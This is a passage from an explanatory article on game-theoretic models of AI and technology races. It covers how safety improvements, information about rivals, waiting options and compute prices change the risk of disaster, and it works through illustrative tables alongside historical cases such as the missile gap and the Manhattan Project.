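| Halves the danger of each unit | 0.25 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Repairs the common flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Makes only modest versions safer | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.62 | −0.6 |
| Makes only powerful versions safer | 0.13 for a step up | 2 | 0.49 | 0.43 | None |

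*Calculated as an illustration.*

Raising A from 2 to 4, as in the earlier case, halves the danger of each unit, and the rivals offset the entire reduction.

Repairing the common flaw multiplies survival by 1.25 at every performance level. As with a single developer, rivals already running a risky system then have no reason to change their performance, whether by a little or a lot, and they keep the whole gain. This is true for either form of contest.

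The discovery that helps only lower-performance systems replaces the exponent C/2 with C²/3 below C = 1.5 and changes nothing above that. A system at C = 1 becomes safer, but a system slightly below it gains even more. Raising C now reduces safety by more than it did before, so both rivals lower C to 0.87. Their response adds to the direct effect, so the offset share is negative. Users of Modeling Cooperation's app can explore the further result that safety insights which do not scale with performance reduce risk, and the rivals' response here may be one reason for it.

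The last discovery leaves systems up to C = 1 as dangerous as they were and cuts the added danger of each unit beyond 1 to a quarter. Nobody was building systems beyond 1, so the direct effect is zero. But going beyond 1 now adds less danger than before, so both rivals raise C to the ceiling, where survival is lower than the 0.49 they started with. Risk rises here even though the race is a ratio contest and the discovery does not help every version of the technology. The two assumptions that Modeling Cooperation lists for the SPT Model are therefore not necessary for such a rise in races generally.

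The rule also explains why A has different effects in the two contests. Doubling A halves the proportional loss at every performance level. In a ratio contest, the reward for extra performance also halves when both rivals double their performance, so they stop at that point, with risk back at its old level. In a difference contest, only rising danger or the ceiling can stop them.

### When performance costs money

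*Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of an online series on modelling AI governance, describes two rivals who buy safety and performance with the same money. Below the ceiling, only fear of disaster restrains them. Each rival can independently cause a disaster, and if neither does, each one's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the basic version, higher performance costs more but does not make a system more dangerous.

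When safety spending becomes more productive in that model, safety rises at any given price. Performance also rises, because the rivals respond to cheaper safety by spending more on competing. When performance spending becomes more productive, performance rises and safety doesn't change. A rival that moved the savings into safety would protect its competitor as much as itself and would fall behind in the contest.

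Some of the safety gain can still be lost through crowding out. To illustrate with the same equations, suppose each rival starts with an 80% chance of not causing a disaster, so the chance of no disaster is 64%. Safety spending then becomes twice as productive. If the rivals kept their safety budgets unchanged, the chance of no disaster would rise to 79%. Because they trim their budgets, it rises only to 75%, an offset share of 0.3. The compensation is much weaker than in the races above because the extra performance does no damage by itself.

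### Helping only one rival

So far, both rivals have received each discovery. Modeling Cooperation also points users of the app to two cases in which only one rival receives it. In the first, improving only the leader's safety can reduce risk. In the second, the leader is at the ceiling, and improving the laggard's safety can also reduce risk. Both claims can be tested in the ratio contest with η and r set to 1, if "leader" means the rival with the better safety technology.

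Without a ceiling, two rivals who both have A = 1 each choose a performance of 0.5, and survival is 0.61. If one rival's A rises to 4, it chooses 1.33 and the other chooses 0.67. The leader then wins two-thirds of the time and is safer than its rival. Overall survival, averaged over who wins, rises to 0.65. The offset share is about 0.7, so compensation is strong but no longer full. The leader is far enough ahead that more performance would improve its chances of winning only a little, so it uses part of the discovery for safety.

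If the laggard then gets the same technology, the rivals are equal again, both go to 2, and survival drops back to 0.61. In this example, sharing the safety method with the competitor undoes the gain in survival. This bears on the puzzle Modeling Cooperation used to introduce the model, in which researchers had given their method to every relevant company.

With a ceiling of 2 and a leader at A = 16, the effect of helping the laggard depends on how much help it gets. The leader stays at the ceiling throughout.

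| Laggard's safety technology | Laggard's performance | Laggard's chance of winning | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 27% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.74 |
| 8 | 2 | 50% | 0.83 |

*Calculated as an illustration.*

Improving the laggard from 1 to 4 makes its system safer to deploy if it wins, but overall survival falls slightly because the laggard wins more often and its system is still more dangerous than the leader's. Once the laggard has also reached the ceiling, it has no more performance to add, so a further improvement to 8 raises overall survival. In this example, whether helping the laggard reduces the risk depends on how far the laggard is from the ceiling, even when the leader has already reached it.

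## What rivals know about each other's capability

In the models described so far, rivals know exactly how capable they are relative to each other, and most start out equal. In a real race, one team may be far ahead before anyone cuts back on safety, and neither team may know it. Armstrong and colleagues used their model to study how this knowledge affects the danger, and found that in many cases the teams were safer when they knew less.

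### When the best performer always wins

A team's capability, x, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to μ, and its performance is x minus its safety level, s. The team with the highest performance always wins. The payoffs are the same as before, with 1 − η for a safe loss.

The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with reducing safety. If μ is 0.2, a team can overcome any lead by giving up 0.2 of safety. If μ is 5, the more capable team will usually win regardless of how much safety either team gives up.

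Armstrong and colleagues solved their race model under three assumptions about what the teams know. The formulas below are for two teams, and safety is set to 1 wherever a formula gives a higher value.

With no information, a team doesn't know even its own capability. "Racing to the Precipice" describes AI research in 2013 as close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Both teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Turning a loss into a win is worth ηs on average, so the expected gain is εηs/μ. The change also reduces the team's expected payoff by ε/2, because the half of races it would have won anyway are now less safe by ε. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(2η).

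With private information, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses a safety level s = x/(1 + η). A strong team expects to win without taking much risk. A weak team can win only against a rival that is also weak, and therefore close in capability, so it takes more risk.

With public information, everything depends on the leader's lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that would be its payoff from winning. Letting the leader win pays (1 − η)s. The laggard therefore concedes as long as s is no higher than Δ/η, and the leader chooses exactly that level:

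Leader's safety = min(1, Δ/η)

If the lead is 0.45 and enmity is 0.9, for example, the leader can set its safety at 0.5. The laggard would have to cut its safety to 0.05 to win, and winning at that level would be worth no more to it than losing. If the two teams are equally capable, the lead is zero, so safety is also zero and disaster is certain.

| Importance of capability, μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
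|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 60% | 75% | 73% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2.88 | 0% | 15% | 28% |

*Risk of disaster with two teams and η = 0.9, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues as an illustration.*

In each row, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information increases the danger, but under their own formulas, public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. With η = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if they are private.

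Public information becomes more dangerous than private information when μ is large. Under private information, the winner takes risks only if its capability is low, which requires both teams to have drawn low values. The chance of that falls as 1/μ². Under public information, the winner takes risks whenever the two teams are close in capability, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ.

Adding teams raises the risk under no information and under public information. Under private information the effect reverses once μ is large, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. With η = 0.5, five teams are more dangerous than two until μ reaches about 3.8, and safer after that.

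### When luck also matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept this structure but replaced the certain win with a difference-form contest of decisiveness m. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a similar contest between two countries, in which technological uncertainty is the opposite of decisiveness.

As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues, including the leader's safety of Δ/η. At lower values of m, safety still rises with a state's own capability under private information, but the formula is an integral over the rival's possible capabilities. There is no general formula under public information, but the case of equal rivals is easy to solve. If a state cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and each unit of probability adds ηs to its expected payoff. The cut also reduces that payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are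 equal when s = 2/(ηm).

Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that, under no information and private information, risk rises with decisiveness (m) unless risk is zero. For public information, they proved only that risk is higher at the extreme of certainty than at that of pure luck. In their simulations of the public case, risk rises sharply with m, then falls slightly once m passes 20.

They also found that whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on decisiveness (m). In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. The next table uses the same values to show why the effect reverses.

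| Decisiveness, m | Public: two equal rivals | Public: leader with a lead of 0.5 | Private: state of average capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

*Level of safety chosen, calculated from the model's equilibrium conditions as an illustration.*

When states know each other's capability, they compete less if the gap is wide but cut safety steeply if it is narrow. The size of that cut depends heavily on how decisive the race is, because a little extra performance changes the odds most in an even contest. As decisiveness (m) falls from 20 to 3, rivals who know they are equal raise their safety from 0.11 to 0.74. A state that doesn't know whether its rival is close has less reason to react, and its safety rises only from 0.39 to 0.63. In an indecisive race, even well-matched rivals are fairly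 careful, and the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the harm of discovering a narrow one.

The switch at 6 is specific to these values of μ and η. When η is 0.9, μ = 1.44 is also the point at which the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give equal risks for the two cases. In the simulation, the extra danger of public information therefore fades again as luck disappears altogether. Emery-Xu and colleagues print a condition that would put this break-even point at μ = 2.84, but it has a cube where the earlier formulas lead to a square.

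### When the loser's safety also counts

In both models, only the winner deploys its technology. But a state may run dangerous tests before it knows whether it will win, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also let overall safety be a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight grows.

With public information, η = 0.9 and m = 6, equal rivals each choose a safety of 0.37 if only the winner's precautions count, and 0.20 if both states' precautions count equally. In the second case, a state's own precautions give it only half as much protection when it wins. They also make the outcome safer when it loses, but at this level of enmity it hardly values a safe loss. The reward for cutting corners is the same in both cases, so each state cuts more of them in the second.

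The problem is worse when rivals are unequal in capability, because the loser is usually the less capable state and has usually cut its safety further. When only the winner's safety affected the risk, much of the loser's recklessness had no consequences.

A careless rival can lead a careful state to choose less safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may view a disaster as worse than autocracies would. They find that a democracy chooses less safety when facing an autocracy than when facing another democracy.

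### The missile gap, Sputnik and the Manhattan Project

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races. These cases are more useful as evidence that a state's beliefs about its rival change how fast it moves than as evidence about danger.

In the late 1950s, the United States believed it was losing the race to build intercontinental missiles. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a private-information race, in which a state that thinks it is weak takes more risk. They think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly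 revealing its capabilities.

The dates only partly fit this reading. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it learned that the estimate was false. In the model, a state that discovers it has such a large lead can choose more safety. The false estimate may explain why the build-up started, but not why it went so far.

The model also cannot represent a successful bluff. Under private information, a state doesn't know its rival's capability but does know how likely each level is, whereas the Americans were badly wrong. In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and so built slowly. In the published version, Soviet leaders instead exaggerate their capability in the hope that the United States will give up. Both accounts fit the same model, so the case is weaker support for it.

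Sputnik is the clearer example of a belief changing behaviour. President Eisenhower had underestimated Soviet progress and given the American satellite programme low priority. After the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its capability by launching Sputnik in October 1957, he quickly gave the delayed Vanguard project higher priority. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January. This matches the prediction that rivals speed up when they discover a narrow gap. It is harder to show that they also became much less safe, and the paper concedes that the Space Race was probably less risky overall than many other technology races.

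Beliefs about both the rival and the technology played a part in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. It was also unclear at first how decisive the technology would be. Estimates in 1939 and 1940 of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments were much more confident of success. The project's spending then grew to 0.4% of American GDP, and it went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

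This sequence fits a race that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more decisive. But before the test, the project's scientists had calculated that ignition was improbable, so it isn't clear how much safety they gave up. A note in the paper also acknowledges that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was plainly going to lose the war, and fear of a German bomb cannot explain those risks.

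South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and no rival raced against it. This is consistent with secrecy preventing competition, but we can infer little from it about how safely South Africa worked.

### Watching what a rival does

In these models each side chooses once, so it can't respond if the other slows down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other over time. Each advances its technology until it decides to stop for good, and the hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology.

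If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can't go beyond the point at which a firm would want to stop even if its rival had stopped, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If firms take very long to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Faster detection can still do harm if each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational and fears it may be a type that never stops. The faster detection is, the less a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. This can destroy an equilibrium in which both firms would have stopped immediately, though the equilibrium returns once detection is fast enough.

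*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same economists, looks at firms that hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A longer delay until deployment lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, the two can hold each other to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. When the risk is low, they cannot do this however short the delay is, and when it is high, they can do it at any delay.

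Knowing a rival's capability can tempt a close competitor to cut corners on safety. Knowing whether the rival is still racing lets a competitor hold back when the rival does. An inspection agreement would probably reveal both, so the results from one-shot models are not by themselves a good argument for secrecy.

### What cheaper safety does

The analysis so far does not include a discovery that reduces the performance lost to safety. To illustrate, suppose each unit of safety reduces performance by c units in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, so that performance is x − cs. The published model has c = 1.

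For two equal rivals who know each other's capability, the earlier calculation changes in one place. A small cut in safety, ε, now gains cε in performance, so it raises the chance of winning by mcε/4 instead of mε/4. The gain and the cost then balance at:

Safety = min(1, 2/(ηmc))

With η = 0.9 and m = 6, halving c from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.37 to 0.74 and lowers the risk of disaster from 63% to 26%. Each rival gives up c × s = 0.37 units of performance both before and after the discovery, and the offset share is zero.

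Safety is complete once c falls to 0.37. If c falls further, both rivals put the resources saved on safety into performance, but this does no harm because no risk remains.

Halving c doubles each state's safety until one of them reaches full safety, whether or not the rivals are equal and in all three cases of what they know about each other. If z is the performance a state gives up, its safety is z/c. Halving c doubles the state's payoff from every choice of z, so the best z stays the same and z/c doubles. In the limit where the best performer always wins, the leader's safety is Δ/(ηc), which also doubles when c halves.

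Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, had already interpreted μ as the difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. In the limit where the best performer always wins, halving the safety cost c has the same effect as doubling μ. The rows of the earlier risk table can therefore also represent safety costs of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with capabilities of up to 0.72. Under public information, the first halving lowers the risk from 73% to 49%, and the second lowers it to 28%. Under private information, the second halving lowers the risk further, from 49% to 15%. The risk remains higher under public information because teams with no lead choose no safety in that limit, however low c is.

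Reducing the performance given up for safety had no such clear effect in the races of the previous section, where rivals could convert the improvement into more performance and often did. The difference comes from the linear tradeoff. Halving c, the performance given up per unit of safety, doubles the survival probability at every level of performance until safety is complete, so one more unit of performance still lowers that probability by the same proportion. The effect is like repairing a flaw common to every version of the technology. Giving up a unit of safety also gains only half as much performance as before, so rivals have no new reason to trade safety for performance.

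In their 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues called it restrictive to assume that the performance given up rises linearly with safety. Suppose instead that the first units of safety require little loss of performance and full safety is out of reach, with s = 1 − e^(−z/c), where z is the performance given up. Equal rivals then choose a safety of 2/(2 + ηmc). With η and m fixed, halving c raises safety from 0.27 to 0.43. Safety would have risen to 0.47 if the rivals had still given up 0.32 units of performance, but they give up only 0.28, so the offset share is about 0.2.

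A curved tradeoff between safety and performance doesn't always bring risk compensation back. If a safety level of s reduces performance by c × s² units, halving c still raises the probability of survival by the same proportion at every performance level, and compensation still offsets none of the safety gain until safety is complete.

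## States that can wait, deploy cautiously or deploy at full power

A state that considers a technology too dangerous today can wait while its researchers learn more about it. The one-shot races above leave out this option, but *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, models a race in which waiting is central. Two states learn about the technology over time, and in each period both decide whether to deploy it or wait, knowing that the other may deploy first. Making the most powerful versions safer can lead the states to stop waiting, and the total risk of disaster can then rise.

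The paper is a draft from November 2022, marked preliminary. No later version seems to have replaced it, and in September 2026 *Cooperating against Catastrophe* still cited it as a 2022 paper.

### How the race works

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both states know both levels. At the end of every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level.

A state's knowledge limits how powerful a version it can deploy. At knowledge level 1, a state can wait or deploy a version with performance 1. At level 2, it can also deploy a version with performance 2. Full deployment means deploying the most powerful version the state's knowledge allows, and partial deployment means deploying the version one step below.

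The risk of a deployment depends only on the gap between a state's knowledge and the performance it deploys. A level-1 state deploying performance 1 runs the same risk as a level-2 state deploying performance 2, because each is deploying at the limit of what it understands. A level-2 state deploying performance 1 runs a smaller risk. A level-3 state has mastered the technology, so its deployments never fail or cause a disaster.

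Below level 3, a deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or simply fail, as a new weapon might in combat. If both states deploy, the one with the more powerful version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. If the versions are equally powerful, the order is random. A powerful version is attractive both because it is more likely to succeed and because it may end the race before a reckless rival gets a turn.

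The payoffs are again 0 for winning, minus enmity for losing and −1 for a disaster. Enmity is always below 1 here, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster. Once a state reaches level 3 ahead of its rival, it deploys and wins. If both reach it together, each wins half the time.

Stafford and colleagues consider only equilibria in which both states follow the same rule, don't randomise, and base their choices solely on current knowledge levels. They pick the least risky of these equilibria, so their results describe the best case.

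### A safer technology and a riskier race

In the main example, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Each state has a 25% chance of advancing each period, and enmity is 0.3. Partial deployment carries a 5% risk of disaster, while the risk of full deployment varies. A version with performance 1 fails harmlessly half the time, and one with performance 2 does so 5% of the time.

- If full deployment carries a risk below about 17%, both states always deploy fully.
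- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader deploys partially. If the laggard catches up, both deploy fully.
- Above about 20%, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy partially.

Stafford and colleagues show the resulting disaster risk as a graph. The table gives values calculated from their rules and parameters.

| Risk of full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Total risk of disaster |
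|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Full | Full | Full | 8.6% |
| 16% | Full | Full | Full | 17.1% |
| 18% | Partial | Waits | Full | 9.4% |
| 20% | Partial | Waits | Full | 9.7% |
| 22% | Waits | Waits | Partial | 3.7% |
| 40% | Waits | Waits | Partial | 3.7% |

*Calculated as an illustration, with enmity at 0.3.*

Safety research lowers the risk of full deployment, which moves the states up the table. When this risk falls from 22% to 18%, the total risk of disaster rises from 3.7% to 9.4%. A further fall to 16% raises the total to 17.1%. Both states are worse off by their own standards, with the leader's expected payoff falling from −0.10 to −0.18 and the laggard's from −0.27 to −0.41.

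Further safety research then helps, but it cannot restore the original level of safety. In this model, full deployment can never be safer than partial deployment, so its risk, and therefore the total risk, stays above 5%.

Making full deployment safer increases the total risk only when it moves the states from one equilibrium to another. Within each equilibrium, the total risk changes smoothly. If the states always deploy fully, cutting the risk of full deployment by one percentage point lowers the total risk by slightly more than a point. If they deploy fully only when tied, the same cut lowers the total by about a seventh of a point, because many races end before the laggard catches up. If they never deploy fully, the cut has no effect.

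The offset share can therefore be very large. A fall from 20% to 16% in the risk of full deployment would have lowered the total risk from 9.7% to 9.2% if the states' behaviour had stayed the same. Instead the total rises to 17.1%, an offset share of between 14 and 15. When the risk of full deployment falls from 22% to 16%, the share has no finite value, because no state was deploying fully at the start. A big enough improvement can still reduce the total risk. When the risk of full deployment falls from 18% to 8%, the total falls from 9.4% to 8.6%, with an offset share of about 0.4.

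This discovery resembles the one in the earlier ratio contest that helped only powerful versions. A level-2 state's modest version stays at 5%, so the powerful version becomes more attractive by comparison.

### Why the states switch

The switch near 20% starts with what happens at a tie. Suppose both states are at level 2 and each expects the other to deploy partially. If both do so, there is a 7.5% chance of a disaster in that period, a 67.5% chance that one of them wins and a 25% chance that the race continues. A win for one side costs each state 0.15 on average, since each is equally likely to be the loser. The race continuing is worth −0.192 to each. A state's expected payoff is therefore:

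−0.075 − 0.675 × 0.15 − 0.25 × 0.192 = −0.224

A state that deploys fully instead will go first. If f is the risk of disaster from full deployment, the state's expected loss from disaster is f. There is also a 5% chance that its attempt fails and the rival gets a turn, which adds 0.014 to its expected loss. Its expected payoff is therefore −(f + 0.014), so full deployment is the better choice whenever f is below 0.21. This is the exact value of the threshold that Stafford and colleagues put at about 20%.

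The leader's earlier decision depends on this one. When f rises above the threshold, the leader stops deploying partially and waits for level 3, even though partial deployment is no more dangerous than before. It waits because being caught now does it less harm. Just below the threshold, being caught would leave the leader in a tie where both states deploy fully, with an expected payoff of −0.34. Just above it, the tie is worth −0.22. The decision is very close in this example, with an expected payoff of −0.096 for waiting and −0.098 for deploying partially in that period.

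The leader switches to full deployment at 17% mainly because the laggard stops waiting. The laggard has only one version it can deploy, which is at the limit of its knowledge, and it prefers deploying that version to waiting once the risk falls below 17%. The leader then has to worry about the laggard winning or causing a disaster, so it deploys fully in order to go first. At f = 16%, full deployment raises the leader's risk from 5% to 16% but gives it an expected payoff of −0.18, compared with −0.27 if it sticks to partial deployment for that period.

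### What Stafford and colleagues proved

Proposition 1 in the draft concerns two states tied at level 2. It assumes that partial deployment carries a low enough risk, and that the less powerful version works neither too often nor too rarely. (If it worked too rarely, the states would wait instead of using it.) Under these assumptions, the risk of full deployment has a threshold below which a safer technology always means a lower total risk. At and above the threshold, the total risk is constant, and lower than it is just below the threshold.

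In the example, the total risk for a tied pair climbs to 22% as the risk of full deployment approaches 21%, then drops to 8.7% and stays there. For races that start with a leader and a laggard, Stafford and colleagues found the result in numerical calculations over a wide range of parameters but did not prove it.

Their choice of the least risky equilibrium matters because there can be more than one. Suppose the states are tied and full deployment carries a 22% risk. It is an equilibrium for both to deploy partially. It is also an equilibrium for both to deploy fully, because a state that held back would only let its rival go first. Fudenberg and Koh find the same kind of coordination problem among firms when the risk is high, with each firm wanting to stop if and only if the other stops.

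In this example, safety improvements can backfire for tied states only if the states coordinate on an equilibrium safer than the riskiest one. In the riskiest equilibrium, they deploy fully at every level of danger, so safety improvements always help them. In a race with a leader and a laggard, safety improvements can backfire even in the riskiest equilibrium, where the total risk jumps once instead of twice, from about 10% to 20%, when the risk of full deployment falls below 19%.

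### Why low enmity makes a backfire more likely

Stafford and colleagues repeat the example with enmity at 0.6. The states then hold back only when the danger is much greater, and both thresholds rise to about 31% and 34%.

| Risk of full deployment | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 16% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| 22% | 3.7% | 23.5% |
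| 30% | 3.7% | 32.1% |
| 32% | 3.7% | 11.3% |
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |

*Calculated as an illustration.*

Higher enmity doesn't lower the total risk in any row, which matches their general finding for the least risky equilibrium. But when the risk of full deployment falls from 22% to 16%, the total risk rises for the low-enmity pair and falls for the high-enmity pair. The hostile states were already deploying fully, so they couldn't become less cautious in response. Modeling Cooperation's claim that safety research does most for companies that don't care about safety follows the same reasoning.

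"More likely" here means that the low-enmity states show restraint over a wider range of danger, so they are more likely to be holding back when a given discovery is made. Hostile states can also be holding back if the technology is dangerous enough, and a discovery can then raise their total risk by more. When the risk of full deployment drops from 40% to 30%, their total risk rises from 8.1% to 32.1%.

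The draft also finds that a race in which a capable laggard faces a bitter rival can be more dangerous than a tied race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were likewise more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

### Which changes to the model preserve the result

Stafford and colleagues tried three extensions. In the first, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Their example is the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. A state then no longer has a reason to deploy early to prevent a rival's disaster. Proposition 1 still holds, because the reward for winning is enough to make states trade safety for performance.

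The second extension removes the perfectly safe stage, so that full deployment at level 3 is as dangerous as at the lower levels. States therefore have less reason to wait, because there is no safe technology to wait for. When one or both states are at level 3, making full deployment more dangerous still raises the total risk and then lowers it. Proposition 1 also holds in the third extension, which adds more states.

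The model still assumes that the speed of research is fixed and that competing costs nothing. If states had to pay heavily to stay in the race, one might deploy a dangerous version just to end the expense. Stafford and colleagues expect this to be rare, because states can seldom move enough resources into research for the cost to become unsustainable, and would usually look for another source of advantage first. They also note that, in the model, a state's chance of a successful deployment doesn't depend on how far behind its rival is. If a race instead ended when the trailing state gave up, corner-cutting might peak when that state was about to do so.

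The paper leaves to future work equilibria in which states randomise, use different strategies from one another or respond to past behaviour. Without responses to past behaviour, the model cannot include agreements backed by threats. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to hold back now, so states that can respond to broken promises might sustain more restraint than this model allows.

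The jumps are probably sudden partly because there are so few versions to choose from. A state in the model can only move from a 5% risk to the full one, with no option in between. With many intermediate versions, the increase might be more gradual, as it was in one of the difference-form races above, though a gradual increase can be just as large.

The draft also varies the danger of a version while keeping the speed of learning fixed. Lower danger and faster learning can have opposite effects. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a lower hazard favours racing, whereas faster safety progress favours pacing. The example here is similar, though the effect of faster learning is small. Doubling each state's chance of advancing, from 25% to 50% per period, lowers the two thresholds from 17.1% and 21.0% to 16.5% and 20.5%. Restraint is then possible at lower levels of danger because the states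 don't have to wait as long for a safe version. However, knowledge in this model brings more power as well as more safety.

### When to share safety findings

Stafford and colleagues apply their results to scientists working on the safety of powerful weapons. They wrote in 2022 that the major military powers had held back from deploying fully autonomous robotic weapons, for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. Some experts expect these weapons to eventually make fewer errors than people. Before then, partial progress could convince governments that the weapons are safe enough to deploy while the risks are still substantial.

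They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until the work can substantially reduce the risk of powerful weapons. They give governments the same warning about sharing safety findings with each other. But they do not claim that such research or sharing is always harmful, because where enmity is high, states may already be willing to deploy their most powerful weapons, and making those weapons safer then reduces the shared risk.

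In practice it would be hard to know how far a discovery must reduce the risk of full deployment to lower the total risk. Suppose the risk of full deployment is 18% in the low-enmity example. A discovery that halves it to 9% would slightly raise the total risk, from 9.4% to 9.6%. The total risk improves only if the risk of full deployment falls below about 8.8%. Researchers would need to know the states' enmity and current restraint as well as the danger of the technology, and a mistake in either direction does harm. If they keep a useful finding secret from states that are already deploying fully, every deployment in the meantime is more dangerous than necessary.

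Stafford and colleagues also suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by working on a less powerful version of a technology, so that states use it instead of a riskier one. In the example, when full deployment carries a 20% risk, lowering the risk of partial deployment from 5% to 3% cuts the total risk from 9.7% to 4.9%. Part of the reduction occurs because tied states now prefer the less powerful version to the more powerful one.

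At 22%, the same improvement raises the total risk from 3.7% to 4.9%, because the leader had been waiting and the safer modest version gives it a reason to deploy immediately. Work on a modest version is therefore less likely to increase risk when states are already using that version or something worse. If they are still waiting, it can lead them to deploy.

Sharing could also come with conditions. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The paper compares this bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power.

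They argue that such a bargain can work where money would not. A leader that pays its rival to stay out will stop paying once it is too far ahead to be caught, and a rival that foresees this can refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the rival close enough to restart the race if the leader breaks its promise. The bargain can hold even when neither state can monitor the other perfectly. But if the rewards for technological dominance are high, it works only when the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

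Stafford and Trager do not model investment in safety, though they expect that an agreement removing one competitor from the race would relieve the pressure to cut corners. Their model therefore doesn't show whether states would offset a shared safety discovery by taking more risks. It does suggest that a leader could ask for restraint in exchange for sharing knowledge.

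## Cheaper computing power and rivals who disagree about the danger

Governments and cloud providers can influence a technology race through the price of computing power, which developers need to make their AI systems both safer and more capable. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen and colleagues found that lowering this price can either reduce or increase the risk of disaster. If only one developer gets the lower price, the effect also depends on what each developer believes about the danger.

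### Buying safety and performance

Each developer chooses how much computing power to buy and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ):

Performance: C = B × Xₚ^β

Safety: s = A × Xₛ^α / C^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task. The exponents α and β measure how quickly results improve with more computing power. If α is 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times as much computing power to double its safety at the same performance. Safety, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one.

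The parameter θ is the strength of the safety-performance tradeoff. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. When it is zero, safety and performance compete only for computing power. It could be negative if only safe systems perform well in the market. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that was capable but unsafe.

Jensen and colleagues connect θ to the "safety tax", AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's term for the extra cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one. A high θ means a large safety tax.

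As in the earlier race where performance cost money, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and any developer can cause a disaster. In a second version, only the winner can cause one. The winner gets 1 and the others get 0, unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer gets −d.

### When a lower price makes the race safer

For identical developers, a lower price raises safety if θ is below α/β and reduces it if θ is above α/β. (The paper's introduction words this condition the wrong way round.)

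When computing power gets cheaper, so do both safety and performance. If developers respond by buying k times as much computing power for each (k > 1), safety is multiplied by k^(α − θβ), so it rises only if θ is below α/β. If θ is above α/β, safety falls, because the extra performance makes the system harder to secure and the extra safety work doesn't fully compensate.

In one of the paper's examples, α and β are both 0.5, so the turning point is θ = 1. The table uses these values for two developers, either of which can cause a disaster.

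| Price of computing power | Survival, θ = 0.5 | Survival, θ = 1 | Survival, θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 74% | 74% |
| 0.25 | 79% | 74% | 72% |

*Calculated from the model as an illustration, with A = 40, B = 4 and d = 0.*

In the last column, cutting the price of computing power to a quarter leads each developer to buy 4.4 times as much for safety and 3.4 times as much for performance. The developers shift towards safety, but not by enough to offset the extra danger.

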